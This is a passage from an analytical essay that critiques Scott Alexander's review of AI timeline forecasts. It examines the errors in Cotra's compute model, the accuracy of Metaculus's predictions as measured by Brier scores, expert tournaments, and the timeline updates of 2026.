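He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure is probably a slip. In the same review, it is also Epoch AI's figure for the actual growth in physical computation. Crox puts Davidson's original assumption at about 2.5, which is also the product of Cotra's long-run rates. At 3.6-fold a year, the gap of 12 orders of magnitude would close in 22 years, around 2042, a decade before Cotra's median.

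The simplified example gives a rough idea of how much each error mattered:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's long-run rates | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| The same, with the image study's rate for algorithms | 3.1 | 24 | 2044 |
| The same, with the actual rate for algorithms | 5.6 | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's figures throughout | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

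Algorithms explain most of the difference, as Alexander argues, but the faster growth of physical computation matters too. (The example is a little unfair to Cotra here, since she did expect a burst of spending before 2025.)

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but he leaves out a second change to the model. Crox found that the new growth rates alone moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also cut the computation required by nearly four orders of magnitude, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work of AI research. He admits that this number is hard to ground in evidence. So the corrected growth rates bring the model much closer to current forecasts, but the last few years of the shift depend on a guess about what AI could already do in 2024.

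Two earlier critics had come close to identifying the problem. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an apparently elaborate model really depended on one assumption, that computation would keep getting cheaper. He was worried about the wrong assumption, but he mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, objected that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for the rates of progress. With ranges, the model would have given early dates a higher probability than the 10% it did.

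### Was it one bad number?

Alexander concludes that Cotra's method was sound and that one bad estimate spoiled the result. He also argues that the kind of change in AI methods Yudkowsky predicted has not happened. The nearest candidate is letting models reason at length before they answer, as has been done since 2024, but he considers this too small a change to count.

Yudkowsky replied under the review that he had meant exactly this and had kept quiet to avoid giving anyone the idea. Nobody can verify that, but he had written in his 2021 essay that even a modest advance within existing methods would ruin the calculation if it cut costs by more than half every two years. Costs fell much faster than that, so Yudkowsky was right on the point that decided the date. However, he gave no median year of his own in the essay, which makes his success much harder to grade than Cotra's failure.

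In a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, a critic went further, arguing that averaging several estimates only helps if each has some connection to reality, and that everyone should have seen from the nematodes that these didn't. Alexander had noted that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. This didn't reassure the critic, since a process that produces absurd extremes may also produce a bad middle estimate.

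Yudkowsky also told an old story about an engineer who charges $5 for making a chalk mark on a broken machine and $495 for knowing where to put it. He valued the 169-page report at $5. He wrote that any bureaucracy can get a sincere employee to produce a long report with a conclusion its leaders won't find shocking.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a similar suggestion more gently. He said social pressure might have more or less fixed the answer in advance, in which case Cotra would have adjusted something else if she had used a better figure for algorithms. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because only one suitable study existed and her other inputs were about right. Ngo pointed to her 2022 update, where she found several ways to shorten the forecast other than raising the rate of algorithmic progress.

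David Schneider-Joseph, another of Alexander's readers, weakened the "one study" defense by pointing out that Hernandez and Brown had also measured progress on other tasks, mostly harder ones. They found that the computation required for them halved every 25 days to six months, depending on the task. Cotra therefore had faster rates available and chose the slow one. She had more freedom than Alexander allows, though this doesn't prove that she was aiming for an acceptable date.

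Schneider-Joseph's main point was about a different input, Cotra's estimate that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain. She based it partly on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a 20-year error in the starting point amounts to an error of more than nine orders of magnitude. Alexander replied that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals of different brain sizes, which should help. He still asked in *Open Thread 422* whether everyone had missed the problem.

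Alexander has an interest in concluding that Cotra's method was good and one number was bad, because AI 2027, the scenario he co-wrote, also relies on forecasts of computing power and algorithmic progress. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that Cotra's report was one of the main things that moved his forecast from around 2050 to around 2030, after he replaced her numbers with his. This supports the model as a way to organize an argument, but it also means that two careful people could use it and get answers 20 years apart.

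Cotra has since joined METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, in hours of human work. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best system would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. In February, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could already do so on tasks of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In March Cotra called her forecast "much too conservative" and said she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

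## Metaculus, and whether AI forecasts carry any information

Metaculus users get regular feedback on their forecasts, unlike the researchers Grace surveyed. Most questions on the site are resolved within a year, and the site then awards or deducts points based on how each user did compared with the others. So the Metaculus date for human-level AI comes from people with a forecasting record, although most of that record is on other subjects.

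Metaculus combines its users' forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users who have forecast well before, then moves the result closer to 0% or 100% to compensate for common biases. Alexander describes only the Metaculus Prediction, but the dates that the site displays for its general-AI questions are Community Predictions.

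### The record on questions with answers

*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Vasco Grilo, 2023) tests the site's forecasts against a simple base-rate rule that goes back to Laplace. The rule uses only the outcomes of earlier questions in the same category, plus one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no". If three of ten earlier questions resolved "yes", the next one gets a chance of 4/12, or 33%. Grilo applied the rule to 1,372 yes-or-no questions (Alexander says 1,373), 56 of them about AI, and measured the results with the Brier score, on which lower is better.

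| Brier score | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate rule | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community Prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.160 | 0.122 |
| Gain of the Metaculus Prediction over the rule | 0.088 | 0.125 |

Alexander gives the two gains as 0.88 and 1.25. A gain of 1.25 is impossible on a scale that runs from 0 to 1, so he probably misplaced the decimal point and meant 0.088 and 0.125. He also writes that the gain on AI was "only about half as big" as the gain overall, but 0.088 is 70% of 0.125. The Community Prediction doesn't fit his description either, because its gain on AI was about a third of its gain overall.

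The rule was also a weak baseline, since it did no better than answering 50% every time. Someone would score 0.160 by giving a 60% chance to everything that happened and 40% to everything that didn't, so the forecasts carried some information, but not much. The scores also average over the whole life of each question, including the last days, when the answer may be nearly obvious. A tenth of the way through a question's life, the Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182 on AI questions and the Community Prediction scored 0.226.

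Metaculus published its own review in 2023, after a critic had called its AI forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 on a small subset of the questions. On all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved, the Community Prediction scored 0.207. The reviewers argued that this score is further from chance than it looks, because even an ideal forecaster scores badly on hard questions. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. In the reviewers' simulation, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

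This is a good defense of the forecasters' honesty about their uncertainty, but a weaker defense of their usefulness. Someone who says 50% before every coin toss gives the right probability without helping anyone predict how the coin will land.

The 88 numeric questions, such as what score an AI will reach or when something will happen, are better evidence. The reviewers scored each one by averaging the Brier scores of every yes-or-no question of the form "will the answer be below this number?" Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172, and the Community Prediction scored 0.096. Here the more elaborate Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse, at 0.103. One of the reviewers said in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numeric questions, and that pushing forecasts toward the extremes made this worse. When human-level AI will arrive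 is also a numeric question, so Metaculus users may be too sure of their dates for it as well.

Metaculus evaluated its own forecasts, and it disagrees with Grilo on one figure. It puts the Metaculus Prediction at 0.182 on AI questions, while he puts it at 0.160. With the higher figure, the gain on AI questions would be 53% of Grilo's overall gain, and Alexander's "about half" would be correct by coincidence.

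### The two questions about general AI

The easier of the site's two main questions is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The harder one, which opened in August 2020, has the same title without the word "weakly".

The easier question requires a single system to pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The technology news site The Decoder adds that the system must read the SAT's math problems from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The harder question requires a system to give expert-level answers on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges.

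The median for the easier question started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It then rose most of the way back to 2055 before falling again around April 2022. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which persuaded much of the public that AI mattered, hardly changed it.

Users who commented on the 2022 drop mostly credited Google's paper on PaLM, a language model much like GPT-3 but trained with more computation. PaLM performed about as well as existing trends predicted. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Alexander was unimpressed. He wrote that users cut 20 years from their forecast after GPT-3, added 15 back "for approximately no reason", and then cut even more because of papers that confirmed what most of them already believed.

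One user replied that confirmation still removes uncertainty, which is true but justifies only a limited change. Suppose someone expects human-level AI in 2030 if the trend holds and in 2060 if it fails, and gives the trend an 80% chance of holding. Her average date is already 2036, so learning that the trend has held should bring it forward by six years. A much larger drop means that users had either seriously doubted the trend or not thought very hard about the question.

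Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested something like the second explanation. He wrote that big announcements make people go through the arguments again, so a forecast can change at the time of an event without changing because of it. He had not forecast on that question for two years before returning to it that spring. His explanation is believable, but it means the predicted date partly reflects how recently people have thought about the question.

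Alexander may have understated how much Metaculus's forecast moved. In his final comparison, he says its date moved by 15 years in three years, but earlier in the essay he says the estimate from three years before was 25 years off. A 25-year change would be about eight years per year, which would make Metaculus less stable than Cotra, whose date moved by six per year.

The swings have continued. Around the time of the essay, The Decoder reported a median of January 2026 for the easier question. No system had met the conditions by the end of that month. A later copy of the question page shows 11 December 2026, and the median has since moved to September 2027. The median for the harder question went from April 2030 to 2033, then back to November 2030. The 2033 figure is for February 2026 and comes from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

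The forecasts for the easier question were first much too late and then somewhat too early, though the second error may have little to do with AI's abilities. In 2022, one of the site's top 100 forecasters said he was less worried about whether an AI could pass all the tests than about whether any particular AI would take them. A company has little reason to test its best model on a 1984 video game and a formal Turing test, so the date may be later than forecast even if an AI could pass.

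### The case for giving up

Alexander considers whether he could have replaced his whole article with the words "we don't know". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a serious case for something close to that in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They describe such probabilities as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened, but the arrival of superhuman AI has no precedent. On this view, a probability contains no more knowledge than the hunch behind it, and it can mislead governments into treating that hunch as a measurement.

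Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, summarizes their position as a rule that forecasts of distant, unique or rare events should not inform policy unless the system involved is purely physical. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she replies that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about the chance that AI destroys humanity. Their argument is weaker against forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, because anyone can check whether the many smaller steps toward it happened on time, while extinction offers far less to check. Their point about unique events still applies, though. Some dates have already proved wrong, such as Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast of superhuman AI by 2020, but there is not yet a successful forecast of human-level AI to learn from.

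In response to Alexander's conclusion, a reader on Astral Codex Ten asked what the practical difference is between "10 to 40 years, with a wide range for error" and not knowing. Others answered that the difference was mostly one of tone, because people hear "we don't know" as "no". One compared saying "we don't know" with a careless shrug to saying it with a furrowed brow.

A better answer depends on the probability Alexander gives to human-level AI arriving in 10 to 40 years, which he left out. Suppose someone knows only that it is between one and a thousand years away, and thinks each tenfold stretch (1 to 10 years, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000) equally likely. She would give the span from 10 to 40 years a probability of log10(4)/3, or about 20%. If Alexander gives it 60%, he is claiming to know much more than she does, but if he gives it 25%, he is claiming to know only a little more, and the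 reader is nearly right.

### Alexander's three replies

Alexander first replies that past forecasts have contained some information. He cites the slight correlation in the 2022 survey, which could easily be chance, and the Metaculus record, which is much stronger. But that record comes mainly from questions that resolve within a year or so.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a tournament in which 169 experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with excellent records) predicted everything from hydrogen prices to human extinction. After 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, the institute compared each person's accuracy with their views on long-term risk. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations were all close to zero. Picking out the people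 with the best short-range records would therefore not have settled which long-range view to believe. Short-range skill could still be useful over decades, since the long-range questions are still open.

Alexander's second reply is that everyone already has a forecast. Almost anyone would say that AI able to beat humans at everything is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia. This refutes the claim that we can know nothing about when such AI will arrive. But people can rule out 20 seconds without a survey, website or model, so the example doesn't support the specific forecasts of 2033 or 2063.

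If the forecasts are better than no information, that is therefore enough reason to listen to them, but the range is justified only if they are accurate to within a couple of decades, and nobody had evidence of this in 2023. Alexander relies instead on the rough agreement of his three sources. These were hardly independent, since Cotra and the Metaculus users both revised their dates in response to the same language models.

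The range also covers the sources' medians, not the full span of dates they considered likely. Cotra's original model put only around half of its probability between 2033 and 2063.

Alexander's third reply is that people cheat when they use the words "we don't know". Some reason that since AI isn't definitely coming soon, it must be a long way off, and others do the reverse. A similar mistake is what he calls the *safe uncertainty fallacy*, reasoning that because something is uncertain, it will turn out fine. Giving a range at least forces people to talk about particular decades.

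This is a good reason to distrust "we don't know" as an argument for doing nothing, but it isn't evidence that the range is right, because an invented range would also make people talk about particular decades. A careful skeptic also doesn't have to assume a particular level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across many possible levels, even a negligible one. In a comment on AI as Normal Technology, a reader named Aryeh Englander still caught them favoring one side. He asked how they could call the forecasts unreliable and also be confident that restricting AI would probably increase the danger.

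### Correcting for bias

Alexander also tells readers not to shift the range to correct for the forecasters' biases. He says that each side in the argument sees bias only in the other, and that the forecasters have already thought hard about their own biases. Someone who shifts the range replaces hundreds of people's guesses about the likely errors with a single guess made on the spot.

In 2023 there was some evidence for Alexander's advice not to adjust the forecasts, since lengthening or shortening the 2016 survey's predicted waiting times would have made them less accurate. But he gave that advice just after reporting that the 2022 survey's errors were all in the same direction.

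Since then, most of the errors have been in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament included three AI benchmarks and a question on when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
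| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Four related questions are a small sample, but the forecasters were pessimistic about AI specifically, not about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually did. Extending the current trend also beat the typical individual across the 38 questions, and the group's median did no better than the trend.

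More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of his fellow panelists, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

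Todd found that the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic: what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress is therefore clearest for benchmarks and revenue, and human-level AI is a different kind of event. This record gives a forecaster good reason to move her date for it earlier, but doesn't show by how much.

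Alexander is right to reject corrections that people make on instinct. A correction based on scored forecasts is more defensible, because anyone can check it and it can point in either direction. He imagines two cheaters, and since 2023 the one who says new things always take the experts by surprise has done much better than the one who says the experts have fallen for hype.

Alexander did not stick to the range himself. In 2025, he put his median in the later 2020s or early 2030s in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He could reply that by then he was working with people who had a more detailed model, which is one of the exceptions the essay allows.

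### The range beside the forecasts of 2026

Counting from 2023, Alexander's range runs from 2033 to 2063. The latest Metaculus dates come from some time after mid-May 2026.

| Forecast | Event | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes the easier tests | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes the harder tests | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
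| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 2039 to 2065 |

Both Metaculus medians are earlier than Alexander's range, but the tests require less than what he meant by transformative AI. A smaller group of users expects about 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence, which would put superintelligence around the start of 2030, also before 2033.

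The expert panel's forecast falls in the middle of the range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panelists gave an 80% chance, so their unconditional medians would be several years later.

The panel's short-range forecasts have not held up well. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a figure of just over three hours. That doesn't refute a median of 2050, but forecasters had been making the same kind of error since 2022.

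The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is at the other extreme. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, something very close to Alexander's event will happen at least five years before his range begins.

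Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on a METR investigation of Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the tests. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which is roughly how Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast.

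They then extended several trends, which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. Much of the evidence comes from the same company, which makes the agreement less impressive. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at under 4%. The team hasn't worked out why the model was wrong but still uses it for the earliest of these dates.

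The group's dates also move a lot. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November he thought 2027 likely. Unlike the Metaculus users who added 15 years back to their forecasts after GPT-3, he and his colleagues could point to specific evidence for their latest change.

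Their forecast is also unusually easy to check, since most of its predictions are for 2027 or earlier. But it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to slow it. If the companies agree, the forecast may never get a fair test.
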